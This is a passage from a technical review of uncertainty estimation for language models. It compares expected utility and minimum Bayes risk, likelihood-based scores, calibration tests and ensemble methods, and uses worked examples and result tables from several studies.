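This difference matters when sameness of meaning is the wrong standard. Wang and Holmes imagine a model that is certain of an answer but can support it with many different facts. Suppose it always names Canberra as Australia's capital and adds one of ten facts at random. Few of its responses entail one another, so semantic entropy is about as high as if the model had named ten different cities at random. A utility that compares only the city gives every pair a score of 1, so the Bayes risk is zero. Style transfer, which means rewriting a text in a different tone, has the reverse problem. Every faithful rewrite has the same meaning, so a test of meaning can't detect the differences in tone that matter for the task.

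Averaging pairwise similarities also has the technical advantage of not requiring answers to be sorted into groups. A model that judges entailment makes mistakes, and it might match the first answer with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third. Scores based on groups need an extra rule to resolve the inconsistency.

The drawback is that someone has to choose the utility. Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, stress that the Bayes rule is guaranteed to be optimal only for the chosen utility and distribution. If BERTScore poorly reflects what readers want from a translation, a system that maximises expected BERTScore will have the same flaw in both its choice of output and its confidence.

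### Two inputs that likelihood puts in the opposite order

A small example shows how the scores can differ. For input A, a model produces four outputs. The first three are similar to one another, and the fourth is an outlier. The table gives their pairwise similarities and their expected utilities, calculated with and without each output's perfect similarity to itself.

| Output | Similarity to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | Expected utility | Without self-comparison |
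|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.7250 | 0.633 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.7375 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.7125 | 0.617 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.4000 | 0.200 |

MBR decoding returns output 2, whose expected utility is 0.7375. The average over all four outputs, 0.644, is the expected utility of returning one of them at random.

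For input B, the model also produces four outputs, but every pair has a similarity of 0.40. Each output's expected utility is (1 + 3 × 0.40)/4 = 0.55, so the best value and the average are both 0.55. The system should trust its answer to A more, whether it uses the best value or the average. If abstaining has a utility of 0.60, the system should answer A and abstain on B.

Suppose that the chosen output for A has a likelihood of 0.05, because many paraphrases share the probability, and the chosen output for B has a likelihood of 0.20. Ranked by likelihood, B comes first, and with a threshold of 0.10 the system answers B and declines A. Both rankings are correct for their own loss. The zero-one risk is 0.95 for A and 0.80 for B, but this difference doesn't matter to a user who would be equally happy with any of A's first three outputs.

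Self-comparison gives every output a free contribution of 1/N, where N is the number of outputs in the set. The two versions of the score are related by

with self-comparison = 1/N + (1 − 1/N) × without self-comparison

In the example, this raises A from 0.65 to 0.7375 and B from 0.40 to 0.55. It shrinks the gap between them from 0.25 to 0.1875 but cannot change their order, because N is 4 for both.

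Counting self-comparison can change the order of inputs if N varies between them, for instance because a program removes duplicates. Suppose a third input has only two outputs, with a similarity of 0.50. With self-comparison, each output has an expected utility of 0.75, which beats A's 0.7375. Without it, the third input scores 0.50 and A scores 0.65. The third input was ahead only because self-comparison contributed two thirds of its score.

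Comparing each answer with itself also inflates its expected utility. If ten sampled answers are all completely different, each still scores 0.10, though no other sample supports any of them. One solution is to use separate samples for the candidates and the possible right answers. Wang and Holmes did this in a translation experiment on when to defer to a costlier predictor, using 8 of their 16 samples for each role. The winning candidate's estimate is still somewhat optimistic, because the candidate was chosen partly for having an estimate that happened to come out high.

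### Testing expected against obtained utility

Ranking A above B is justified only if the model's distribution is a decent guide to the truth. If A's three similar outputs share a mistake, the chosen one might score a utility of only 0.20 against the real answer. If B's chosen output scores 0.60, likelihood ranked the two better. Wang and Holmes acknowledge that their measure is not guaranteed to beat heuristic alternatives on practical tasks, particularly if the language model is "severely miscalibrated".

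Part of this argument can be tested empirically. The proposed test is to record, for each input with a known reference answer, the expected utility of the returned output and the utility it actually obtains against the reference. Inputs with similar expected utilities are then grouped, and the two averages are compared in each group. The calibration error is the average absolute gap between these averages, weighted by group size.

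Suppose that expected utility is 0.90 and obtained utility is 0.80 on 200 inputs, both are 0.60 on another 200, and expected utility is 0.30 and obtained utility is 0.40 on the remaining 100. The calibration error is (200 × 0.10 + 200 × 0 + 100 × 0.10)/500, or 0.06. A reliability diagram, which plots obtained against expected utility, would show that the model is overconfident when expected utility is high and underconfident when it is low.

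The usual definition of calibration requires a model to give each possible string the probability with which that string really occurs. This does not suit free text, because a model that always writes longer answers than the references fails however accurate its answers are. Wang and Holmes instead require each level of similarity to an output to occur as often as the model's distribution implies, so differences that the utility ignores do not count. Their calibration error becomes the standard one for classifiers when the utility is exact match. With a graded utility, there is no need to choose a cutoff between right and wrong answers.

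A score can pass the calibration test and still rank answers badly. The claim that no ranking can beat expected utility requires estimates that are right for every input, but the test only checks averages over groups. A small calibration error therefore doesn't prove the claim, although a large one is evidence against it.

Calibrated scores do have a practical advantage over a good ranking because they stay useful when costs change. *BAS* (2026), a paper on evaluating confidence, rescales the payoff scheme of Terven and colleagues and averages the payoff over all levels of required confidence. Truthful confidence then gives the highest expected payoff, so an owner with calibrated scores can move the threshold whenever the cost of an error changes, without collecting new labelled data.

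### The question-answering experiment

Wang and Holmes ran their test on five sets of questions: TriviaQA, NQ-Open, CoQA (conversations about a passage), SciQ (science questions with short answers), and TruthfulQA (questions meant to get a model to repeat common human falsehoods). They drew 1,000 questions from each set, then removed those from TriviaQA and NQ-Open whose reference answers were clearly out of date.

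Wang and Holmes tested models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 families. As the utility function, they used GPT-4o-mini's rating of how consistent two answers to the same question were, and they estimated expected utility from 10 samples per question. They evaluated one randomly sampled answer to each question rather than the best candidate, so the experiment shows how well agreement predicts the quality of a random answer. It does not directly test the scores that come with MBR decoding.

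Expected utility was compared with two ways of asking a model about its own confidence. In one, developed by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, the model sees a proposed answer along with other sampled answers and estimates the probability that the proposed one is true. In the other, from Tian and colleagues in 2023, the model answers and then states a probability in a follow-up turn.

Expected utility generally had the lowest calibration error, with TruthfulQA as the only exception. This fits the theory's weak point, since a model that has learned a popular falsehood will tend to repeat it across samples. In reliability diagrams for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, all the methods could be overconfident when uncertainty was low, which is the range where a selective system releases most of its answers. The prompted methods could also be underconfident when uncertainty was high.

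The comparison favours expected utility in one respect, because only that method used GPT-4o-mini's ratings to compute its confidence, and those ratings also determined the obtained utility. A model's stated probability of being correct can't account for how generously the rater scores a half-right answer. Wang and Holmes acknowledge the asymmetry and reply that users often have a utility function, or a stand-in for one, and that being able to use it is an advantage. The reply is fair if the aim is to predict that utility, but the asymmetry means the experiment can't show that sampling reveals more about factual correctness than asking the model does. Sampling also takes more computation, since it requires ten outputs and the comparisons between them instead of one extra prompt.

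Wang and Holmes also looked at instruction tuning, which trains a raw "base" model to follow requests. Tian and colleagues had found that this tuning raised the calibration error of token probabilities by 0.1 to 0.2 on three of the question sets. Wang and Holmes found that it worsened the calibration of expected utility much less for Llama-3.1-70B, again except on TruthfulQA. For Gemma-2-27B, calibration often improved. On the two question sets they inspected, Gemma's answers got better after tuning, while its samples varied about as much as before.

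Selective prediction with expected utility also held steady or improved after tuning, whereas Tian and colleagues found that selective prediction with token probabilities consistently got worse. Wang and Holmes measured this with AUARC, which rises when a model's answers improve even if its ranking of them does not. The result therefore shows that tuning did not harm selective prediction overall, but not that the confidence scores became better at separating good answers from bad.

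### Why agreement can match accuracy, and what breaks the match

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why sampled agreement should be calibrated. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by final answer, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence in it. As with self-consistency, this share is the highest expected utility when utility is exact match on the final answer, so their experiments test a simple form of the MBR score.

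Nakkiran and colleagues explain calibration through the loss that models minimise when learning to predict text. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer for a whole class of questions but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every phrasing of that answer would reduce the training loss. If that adjustment is easy to learn, training should already have made it. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the loss. They also conjecture that training finds all the easy adjustments, and support this with partial proofs and experiments.

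To make the adjustment, a model must in effect predict how likely it is to reach each answer before it writes the first word. That is plausible for a question about a capital city, but much less so for a hard mathematics problem that the model works through step by step, because the final answer emerges only at the end. The theory also covers only training that minimises the usual prediction loss, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning.

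The results of more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters largely matched these predictions. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, the small ones about as well as the large ones. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained on example responses were better calibrated than a version trained further on people's preferences between responses.

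Step-by-step reasoning, by contrast, made base models underconfident on school mathematics problems. The most common answer was almost always right, but it often led by only a modest margin. Expected utility is then low even though MBR decoding returns the right answer, so a system with a high threshold would abstain unnecessarily.

These results qualify Wang and Holmes's reassuring finding about instruction tuning, which rests on far fewer models. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of long scientific answers, also describes earlier evidence as consistently showing that base models are better calibrated than tuned ones. The kind of tuning probably matters more than whether a model was tuned at all. Most deployed assistants were tuned in ways the theory does not cover, and many reason at length before they answer, so their owners should check calibration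 instead of assuming it.

Wang and Holmes's argument depends on agreement among samples tracking correctness, and developers can also train a model for this. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a method that samples a group of answers and has a judge mark their correctness and their agreement with each other. One reward shifts probability towards correct answers, and another shapes the agreement among samples so that it tracks correctness.

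### Bayes risk over labels, sets and graphs

So far, the system has been able to return only texts that the model produced. Often the text just expresses something simpler, such as a label or a list. In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) convert each sampled response into that simpler form and compute the Bayes risk on the converted responses. For many forms, a short formula gives both the best possible answer and its risk.

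| Form of the answer | Loss | Best answer | Minimum Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 1 if the labels differ, otherwise 0 | The most probable label | 1 − its probability |
| A set of items | Number of items wrongly included or left out | Every item with a probability of at least ½ | Sum of min(p, 1 − p) over the items |
| A graph of facts | Number of links wrongly included or left out | Every link with a probability of at least ½ | Sum of min(p, 1 − p) over the links |
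| A vector of length 1 that represents meaning | 1 − cosine similarity | The mean vector μ, rescaled to length 1 | 1 − the length of μ |
| A probability distribution | Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are | The mean distribution | Entropy of the mean − mean entropy |

Suppose a model lists Switzerland's official languages 20 times. German and French appear in every list, Italian in 18, Romansh in 11 and English in 3. The best set contains the first four because each appears in more than half the lists, even if few lists had exactly those four. The risk, which is the estimated number of mistakes, is 0 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.70. If the lists had nothing in common, no item would reach one half and the best answer would be the empty set. Tomov and colleagues point out that this amounts to a built-in form of abstention.

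Converting responses into probability distributions helps with questions that have no single right answer. Each sampled response assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and the risk measures how much the samples disagree. If every sample gives a coin toss a 50% chance of heads, the risk is zero, even though the outcome is as uncertain as it can be. A score that compared sampled guesses of "heads" and "tails" would wrongly suggest that the model lacks knowledge.

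Daheim and Gurevych keep the output as text and average its utility over a short list of possible states. For a draft review of a scientific paper, the states are the scores that the paper might deserve. With 20 drafts and 5 possible scores, this takes 100 evaluations, whereas comparing every draft with every other takes 400. The probabilities of the states still have to be sensible. When they prompted one model, Qwen3-14B, to predict review scores without examples, it put nearly all its probability on a single score, which leaves almost no uncertainty to average over.

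Tomov and colleagues add a theoretical reason to take a high risk seriously. If there is one true answer, its Bayes risk is the average loss of the model's samples measured against it. The minimum Bayes risk is the lowest value that any answer reaches, so it cannot exceed this average. A high minimum risk therefore proves that the model's samples are, on average, far from the true answer.

The proof, however, concerns the samples, not the answer the system returns. If 40% of the samples give the right label and the rest are spread over many wrong ones, the minimum risk and the average loss of a sample are both 0.6, but the returned label is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues observed much the same pattern when base models reasoned through mathematics problems. The bound also does not guarantee that a low minimum risk means a low loss, since a model that always repeats the same wrong answer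 has a minimum risk of zero.

Tomov and colleagues drew 20 samples per input from each of four models in the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They compared Bayes risk with other scores by PRR, computed up to a rejection rate of 50%. Averaging their figures over the four models gives the following results.

| Task and measure of quality | Bayes risk | Semantic entropy | Sequence likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
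| Questions with one answer, exact match | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Questions with several answers, set distance | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Finnish–English translation, COMET | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| News summaries, graph distance | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| News summaries, AlignScore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| News summaries, F1 on the graph's links | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Questions answered with probabilities, Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

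By their ranking, Bayes risk was the best score on four of the five answer types and competitive on the fifth, single labels. The structure adds little for single labels, and plain label entropy has the same average PRR as Bayes risk, 0.60.

The comparison with likelihood is not quite even, because the likelihoods were computed for beam search outputs, while the quality figures are for the answers that Tomov and colleagues synthesised from the samples. They also tested how well the scores predicted the quality of the beam search outputs, and Bayes risk again performed strongly.

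On the summaries, the advantage of Bayes risk depends heavily on whether the loss matches the measure of quality. Its lead is largest, 0.60 against 0.18, when the graph distance serves as both. Bayes risk is still well ahead when quality is measured by AlignScore, which was not used to compute the risk. But SAR, a score that weights the similarities between samples by their probabilities, does better than Bayes risk when quality is measured by F1, with an average of 0.32.

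## The case for averaging over several models

Every score so far has relied on a single model's probabilities. Daheim and colleagues question whether one model approximates the true distribution of answers well enough. Training produces one set of parameters (weights), but when data is scarce, many other sets would fit the data about as well and could give different outputs for a new input. They propose averaging expected utility over several plausible models, both when choosing an output and when deciding whether to abstain.

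### Expected utility under uncertain weights

Bayes' theorem gives the plausibility of a set of weights θ in light of the training data D:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) · p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the plausibility of the weights before training, and p(D | θ) is the probability of the training data given those weights. The result is called the posterior. Nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network, so people use an approximation q(θ) instead.

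With several plausible models, the probability of an output is its average probability across them, weighted by q. Putting this average into the formula for expected utility gives

U(y') = Σ E[p_θ(y | x)] · u(y, y') = E[U_θ(y')]

where E is the average over models and U_θ(y') is the expected utility of y' under one of them. The second step only swaps the order of the two averages, which is allowed if the utility is bounded or never negative. An output's expected utility is therefore the average of its expected utilities under the individual models.

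Suppose four equally plausible models assign a translation expected utilities of 0.90, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.35. If abstaining has a utility of 0.60, a system that uses only the first model will answer, but one that averages all four will abstain because the average is 0.50.

The score also falls when the models have different top-scoring outputs. Suppose each of two models gives its own top-scoring output 0.90 and the other's 0.30. Both outputs then average 0.60. The highest average score can never exceed the average of the models' highest scores, and the two are equal only if some output has the highest score under every model.

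### Three ways to estimate it

Suppose a system has M models and generates N outputs with each. The simplest estimator pools all M·N outputs, including repeated strings, in one hypothesis set and compares each output with the whole set. With four models and ten outputs each, this takes 40² = 1,600 utility calls, of which 1,200 compare outputs from different models.

An estimator that needs less computation scores each output only against outputs from the same model, then sums the utilities across models. The amount of computation that Daheim and colleagues report, and their formula for the average score, fit only comparisons within each model. However, their printed formula for the best output's score sums over every model's outputs, which would make it identical to pooling.

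The third estimator combines the models during generation. At each step, the system averages the models' next-token probabilities, samples a token from the average, and gives that token to all the models. This produces a single set of outputs, which the system then compares as in ordinary MBR decoding.

| Estimator | Utility calls | With 4 models and 10 outputs each | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|---|
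| Pool all outputs | (M·N)² | 1,600 | Only the generated texts |
| Score within each model, then sum | M·N² | 400 | Only the generated texts |
| Average token probabilities | N² | 100 | Token probabilities from every model |

For the third estimator, ten outputs means ten in total, but all four models must run for every token. The models must also share a vocabulary, and fitting them all on one graphics processor can be difficult. The first two estimators work even with commercial models that return only text.

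Averaging models token by token can give different probabilities from averaging them over whole outputs. Suppose one model always answers "New York" and another always answers "Los Angeles", but the second model gives "York" a probability of 0.6 if it is forced to start with "New". Averaging over whole outputs gives "New York" a probability of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, while averaging token by token gives it 0.5 × (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4. The missing 0.1 goes to other answers that start with "New", which neither model would give on its own.

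Scoring within each model also misses disagreement between models, which is a more serious drawback for abstention. Suppose two models each produce two outputs, with a similarity of 0.9 between outputs of the same model and 0.2 between outputs of different models. Counting self-comparisons, the average similarity is 0.95 within each model but only 0.575 in the pool, where outputs of different models are also compared.

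Utility calls can take up a small share of the running time. Daheim and colleagues timed three set-ups of a fine-tuned Gemma-2B (2.5 billion parameters) on turning restaurant data into sentences, each with 1,600 utility calls. One model with 40 outputs took 6,226 seconds, four pooled models with 10 outputs each took 5,880, and four models with 20 outputs each, scored separately, took 6,299. The utility calls took only about 400 seconds in each set-up.

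### Where the models come from

Daheim and colleagues obtain plausible models in two main ways. The one that needs less compute uses IVON, a training algorithm that learns a Gaussian distribution for every weight instead of a single value. IVON needs about as much compute as ordinary training. Drawing a value for each weight from its distribution gives a complete model, and repeating the draw gives another without more training. They usually drew four models.

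The other way is a deep ensemble of separately trained models. Each run starts from different random weights and uses a different data order. Four models take four times as much training as one, but they can end up further apart than four draws from a single Gaussian. Daheim and colleagues ran IVON four times and took the mean weights from each run.

They also tried a snapshot ensemble, a compromise that combines distributions saved at different points in one training run, so it adds no training time.

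The variance that IVON learns for a weight is

σ² = 1 / (λ · (h + δ))

Here h measures how sharply the training loss curves as that weight changes, and δ is a small constant. If a small change would greatly raise the loss, h is large and the draws stay close to the mean. λ acts as an inverse temperature, so dividing it by ten multiplies every variance by ten. Lowering λ changes the models themselves, unlike changing the sampling temperature.

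Drawing more varied models helps only up to a point, because models far from the mean may translate badly. Daheim and colleagues measured variety by translating each sentence greedily with every model in an ensemble and subtracting the average BLEU between these translations from 100. More varied ensembles generally translated better, and drawing models at a higher temperature could increase both variety and quality. These results cover only the quality of the chosen translations, not the ranking of inputs for abstention.

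### The selective prediction experiment

The abstention experiment used German-to-English translation from IWSLT14, a collection of translated talks. The model was a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with 39.5 million parameters, trained from scratch on about 160,000 sentence pairs. The test set has 6,750 sentences, and the utility function was BLEU.

The single model produced 40 outputs per sentence. The ensembles that scored outputs within each model used 20 outputs from each of their four models, so both set-ups needed 1,600 utility calls. They had twice as many candidates as the single model but compared each one with half as many outputs. Token averaging used a beam size of 10, so it needed only 100 calls.

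The results appear in a figure with four panels, each plotting quality against a fraction of the test set, marked from 0 to 0.8. The quality metric seems to be BLEU, because the vertical scale has marks at 30 and these systems score in the 70s on COMET, a neural measure of translation quality. If so, BLEU was both the utility and the evaluation metric, which favours all the confidence scores that use it.

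The first panel compares ways of building and scoring the hypothesis set. Sampling worked much better than beam search. Averaging the scores of all outputs worked slightly better than using the score of the best output, especially with beam search.

In the second panel, which covers draws from a single Gaussian with outputs from beam search, selective prediction improved as the temperature rose. This supports the idea that models need to differ enough for their average to be informative, although a higher temperature may also have changed translation quality.

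In the third panel, which compares posteriors using beam search, the single model failed completely to indicate when to abstain. Token averaging could also be unreliable, even with a deep ensemble. Scoring within each model did much better, and the deep ensemble did best.

The last panel repeats the comparison with sampling. Every method worked well, including the single model, but the ensembles did better than the single model, and more expressive posteriors brought larger gains. Averaging over models therefore helped much less when the hypothesis set was already good.

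The baseline in this experiment, which Daheim and colleagues label "MBR@mean", is MBR decoding with one model whose weights are the means of the Gaussian. Its confidence score is expected utility under that model, not sequence likelihood. The experiment therefore compares expected utility under one model with expected utility under several, and it provides no evidence on whether either is better than likelihood.

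### Better translations or a better ranking?

The deep ensembles also translated better, which raises their curves even if their confidence scores rank inputs no better. Daheim and colleagues give these BLEU scores for the whole IWSLT14 test set:

| System | Outputs | Sampling | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 40 | 34.53 | 36.07 |
| Four draws from one Gaussian, scored within each model | 20 each | 34.65 | 35.99 |
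| Deep ensemble, scored within each model | 20 each | 35.42 | 37.42 |
| Deep ensemble, pooled | 10 each | 36.03 | 38.30 |
| Deep ensemble, token averaging | 20 in total | 34.61 | 38.56 |

The first three rows match systems in the abstention experiment. At full coverage, the deep ensemble already leads the single model by 0.89 BLEU with sampling and 1.35 with beam search. With sampling, where all the curves were good, this initial lead could account for much of the ensemble's advantage. A PRR for each system would help separate the lead from any improvement in choosing when to abstain, but Daheim and colleagues report none.

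Better translations can raise a selective-prediction curve, but they cannot explain why, with beam search, the single model's score was no use for choosing which sentences to reject. The four draws from one Gaussian are the most informative comparison because they translate no better than the single model, so any advantage they have in selective prediction must come almost entirely from better ranking. That advantage may not come from weight uncertainty alone, since the ensembles also used shorter beam lists.

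Disagreement between models may not have caused the improvement. If the ensembles compared outputs only within each model, as the stated amount of computation implies, two models could contradict each other without lowering the average score. The gain would then come from averaging four models' estimates of how much their own outputs vary. The experiment did not include a pooled score, which measures disagreement between models directly.

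The evidence is also limited to one language pair and one small model, and the curves have no error estimates. Daheim and colleagues averaged the single-model and Gaussian results over four training runs, but a single deep ensemble requires four runs. The deep ensemble's lead may therefore depend partly on one lucky set of runs.

The other experiments cover larger models but measure only output quality. Pooling raised the fine-tuned Gemma-2B's BLEU on English–German translation from 19.73 to 20.89 with models drawn from one Gaussian, and to 21.24 with a deep ensemble. Fine-tuning changed only about 0.9 million newly added parameters, so the posterior covered a tiny part of the model. The single Gaussian, which takes less compute, came close to the deep ensemble here but brought no consistent gain over a single model for translation models trained from scratch.

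They also combined larger models from different developers without any training, which they describe as a crude approximation to sampling from the posterior. On IWSLT17, single models averaged 24.59 BLEU. Pooling the outputs of three models raised this to 29.12, while comparing outputs only within each model raised it to 26.50. Comparisons between models therefore seem to provide useful information, although pooling used three times as many utility calls.

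### Earlier evidence from unfamiliar inputs

If a single model is untrustworthy because data is scarce, averaging should help most when the training set is small or the input is unlike anything in it. Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020) tested this in *Wat zei je?* with an earlier method of the same kind. They used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. If dropout stays on after training, each run uses a slightly different network, and these networks act as approximate draws from the posterior.

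Their system translates a sentence by beam search with each of N such networks. It then sums (1 − BLEU)² over every pair of translations to get a disagreement score, which therefore only compares outputs from different networks. It returns the translation that agrees most with the rest, which is MBR decoding with a pooled set of one output per network. They compared the disagreement score with the length-adjusted likelihood of an ordinary beam-search translation.

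Likelihood was slightly better than disagreement for choosing which translations to keep when the model had 4.6 million training pairs and the test sentences came from a similar source. Disagreement was substantially better with only 50,000 or 100,000 pairs. It was also substantially better when Xiao and colleagues trained a model on 284,000 pairs of news commentary and tested it on news and European Parliament speeches.

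In another experiment, a model trained to translate German received Dutch sentences. The two languages share many words, so the model produced long, repetitive nonsense instead of failing in an obvious way. Average disagreement was about two to four and a half times as high for Dutch as for German, depending on translation length. When the test set mixed 3,000 sentences of each language, the score separated the two groups well, and the most confident half of the translations was nearly as good as it would have been with a German-only test set.

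This is better evidence for the argument about weights than the IWSLT14 experiment, because it varies the amount and kind of training data and includes likelihood as a baseline. But the disagreement method returns a different translation from the one that likelihood scores, so the curves mix output quality with ranking, as they did in the IWSLT14 experiment. The Dutch test is also an extreme case, and a current multilingual model would translate the Dutch.

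*On Uncertainty Calibration and Selective Generation in Probabilistic Neural Summarization* (2023) reports a similar pattern for summaries. Methods that used several models had better abstention curves than single-model methods on XSum, which has one-sentence summaries of news articles, and on Reddit posts. They did not help on CNN/DM, another news dataset, where summaries copy more from the source and a single model was already fairly well calibrated. The paper suggests that an ensemble can become underconfident on such an easy task.

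### Models from different developers

Training several large language models just to measure uncertainty would be very expensive, but many developers have already released comparable ones. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost et al., 2026) uses five such models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. It comes closest to an independent test of averaging over several models on modern systems.

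Their main score, total uncertainty, is one minus the average similarity between the evaluated model's answers and those of the set of models. They compare it with self-disagreement, one minus the average similarity among the model's own answers. They use the difference between the two to measure uncertainty about the choice of model. In the earlier example of two contradictory models, self-disagreement would be 0.05 and disagreement with the other model would be 0.80.

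One score used ten answers sampled from a single model, and the other used two from each of the five models. A larger model, Llama-3-70B, judged only the first answer from the model being evaluated. Both scores therefore ranked the same answers, which avoids the problem with translation quality in the IWSLT14 experiment. Averaged over the five models, total uncertainty had a lower (better) AURC on all ten tasks. The table shows five of them.

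| Task | AURC, own answers only | AURC, several models | Accuracy at 90% coverage, own answers only | Accuracy at 90% coverage, several models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 0.304 | 0.206 | 64.9% | 66.9% |
| TriviaQA | 0.254 | 0.208 | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.391 | 0.335 | 54.0% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.220 | 0.195 | 74.4% | 74.2% |
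| German–English translation | 0.028 | 0.010 | 96.2% | 96.0% |

The advantage depends heavily on coverage. At 90% coverage, several models gave higher accuracy than one on only four of the ten tasks, but at 80% they did so on eight. AURC gives extra weight to the most confident answers, where most of the gain apparently lies. The extra models would therefore add little to a system that abstains on one input in ten, but could add much more to one that releases only its safest answers.

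The samples are also small, since Hamidieh and colleagues used only the first 100 prompts from each data set. On the translation task, the five models' accuracies imply only 28 errors in 500 translations, and some of those errors were probably on the same sentences. The large relative drop in AURC on that task is therefore based on very few mistakes, though a consistent direction across ten tasks is more convincing than any single result.

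Their tests support Daheim and colleagues on the value of using varied models. When copies of the same model, with random noise added to their weights, replaced the other developers' models, the score sometimes improved on self-disagreement, but the gains were smaller overall. Copies that are too similar repeat each other's answers, as do draws from a narrow Gaussian.

Variety helps only if the other models are reasonably competent. The average gives every model the same weight, so a weaker model's wrong answer makes a correct answer look doubtful. Bayes' theorem would give less weight to a model that explains the data poorly. On GSM8K, Llama was the most accurate of the five models, with 69% of its answers correct. Hamidieh and colleagues measured how often a wrong answer received higher uncertainty than a right one, where 50% is chance. For Llama, this fell from 73% using its own answers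 alone to 63% using total uncertainty, which also takes the other models' answers into account.

A stronger model can still benefit from comparison with weaker ones. On TriviaQA, comparing Qwen2.5-32B with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters ranked its answers better than self-disagreement did. The method works best when a question has one right answer that all the models phrase similarly, and less well for summaries, which can be good in many ways.

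Disagreement can also be measured without generating text from every model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses cross-model perplexity, which measures how improbable the first model's answer is under a second model. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, this score gave higher accuracy than an entropy score at nearly every coverage level, averaged over 15 pairs of models. Cross-model perplexity is based on likelihood, not expected utility, so a second model can help even without a similarity function.

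## The case for likelihood, alone or combined with agreement

Sequence likelihood can be computed from the returned output alone, whereas expected utility requires several outputs and a way to compare them. The model already computes each token's probability while generating the output. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* that likelihood is also a principled measure of uncertainty. Vashurin and colleagues think likelihood works best when multiplied by a measure of disagreement between samples, a method they call CoCoA.

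### Scores from a single pass

Software usually reports likelihood as its negative logarithm, −log p(y | x), which is 0 for a certain output and grows as the output becomes less probable. Perplexity adjusts this for length. It divides by the number of tokens L before removing the logarithm:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) · log p(y | x))

This adjustment can reverse a ranking completely. In each of the three outputs below, every token has the same probability.

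| Tokens | Probability of each token | Likelihood | −log p | −log p per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.02 | 0.51 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 1.63 | 0.16 | 1.18 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 2.05 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

Likelihood ranks the shortest output as the most certain, and perplexity ranks it as the least certain.

The better order depends on what the extra tokens contribute. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the model gives the year 1932 a probability of 0.5. The likelihood is 0.5 whether the model answers with the year alone or with a ten-token sentence whose other nine tokens are certain. But the negative log-likelihood per token falls from 0.69 to 0.07, so perplexity makes the same guess look much safer in a full sentence.

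Likelihood has the opposite problem when the model is unsure only about wording. If the model is sure of the year but chooses between two equally likely words at five points in the sentence, the likelihood is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, and the answer looks far more doubtful than the guess. Dividing by length doesn't help if both sentences have ten tokens, because the negative log-likelihood per token is 0.35 for the sure answer and 0.07 for the guess.

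One refinement, TokenSAR, weights each token by how much the text's meaning changes when that token is removed. If the year gets 80% of the weight, the guess scores 0.55 instead of 0.07. But TokenSAR needs a similarity model, so it is less simple than likelihood alone.

Mean token entropy is the entropy of the distribution over the next token, averaged over positions, so it also depends on the tokens that the model could have chosen instead. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.6. If a single alternative has the other 0.4, the entropy is 0.67. If 40 alternatives share it equally, the entropy is 2.15, though the likelihood of the chosen token is the same. The score still can't distinguish a choice between two synonyms from a choice between two dates.

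### What simplicity buys

Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* that likelihood requires almost no computation beyond generation, because many commercial services can return token probabilities along with the text. Likelihood can't be computed if a service returns only text. Mean token entropy requires more information than likelihood, because it uses the whole token distribution at every step.

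Likelihood also leaves fewer choices to make, since there is no similarity model, number of samples or sampling temperature to pick. With greedy decoding, it gives the same score for the same input each time, while an average over samples varies from run to run. For example, if each sample is equally likely to match the output perfectly or not at all, an average over ten samples has a standard error of 0.16.

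Aichberger and colleagues make the point about noise more precise by comparing two quantities that one might estimate from samples, the highest log-probability of any output and the entropy. For plain sampling, these numbers of samples are enough to get within a tolerance ε with probability 1 − δ:

highest log-probability: N ≥ ln(1/δ) / P

entropy: N ≥ (b − a)² · ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

P is the total probability of all outputs whose log-probability is within ε of the highest, and b − a is the range of possible log-probabilities. If P is 0.3, ten samples are enough to estimate the highest log-probability to within ε with 95% confidence. If b − a is 20 and ε is 1, the entropy bound gives 738 samples.

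This comparison counts less against expected utility than against entropy, because a similarity between 0 and 1 has a range of 1 however long the texts are. For a tolerance of 0.1, the same inequality requires 185 samples. That is still many more than most systems draw, so sampling noise is a fair objection. But both formulas give worst-case guarantees, so fewer samples will often be enough.

### Likelihood as a minimum Bayes risk

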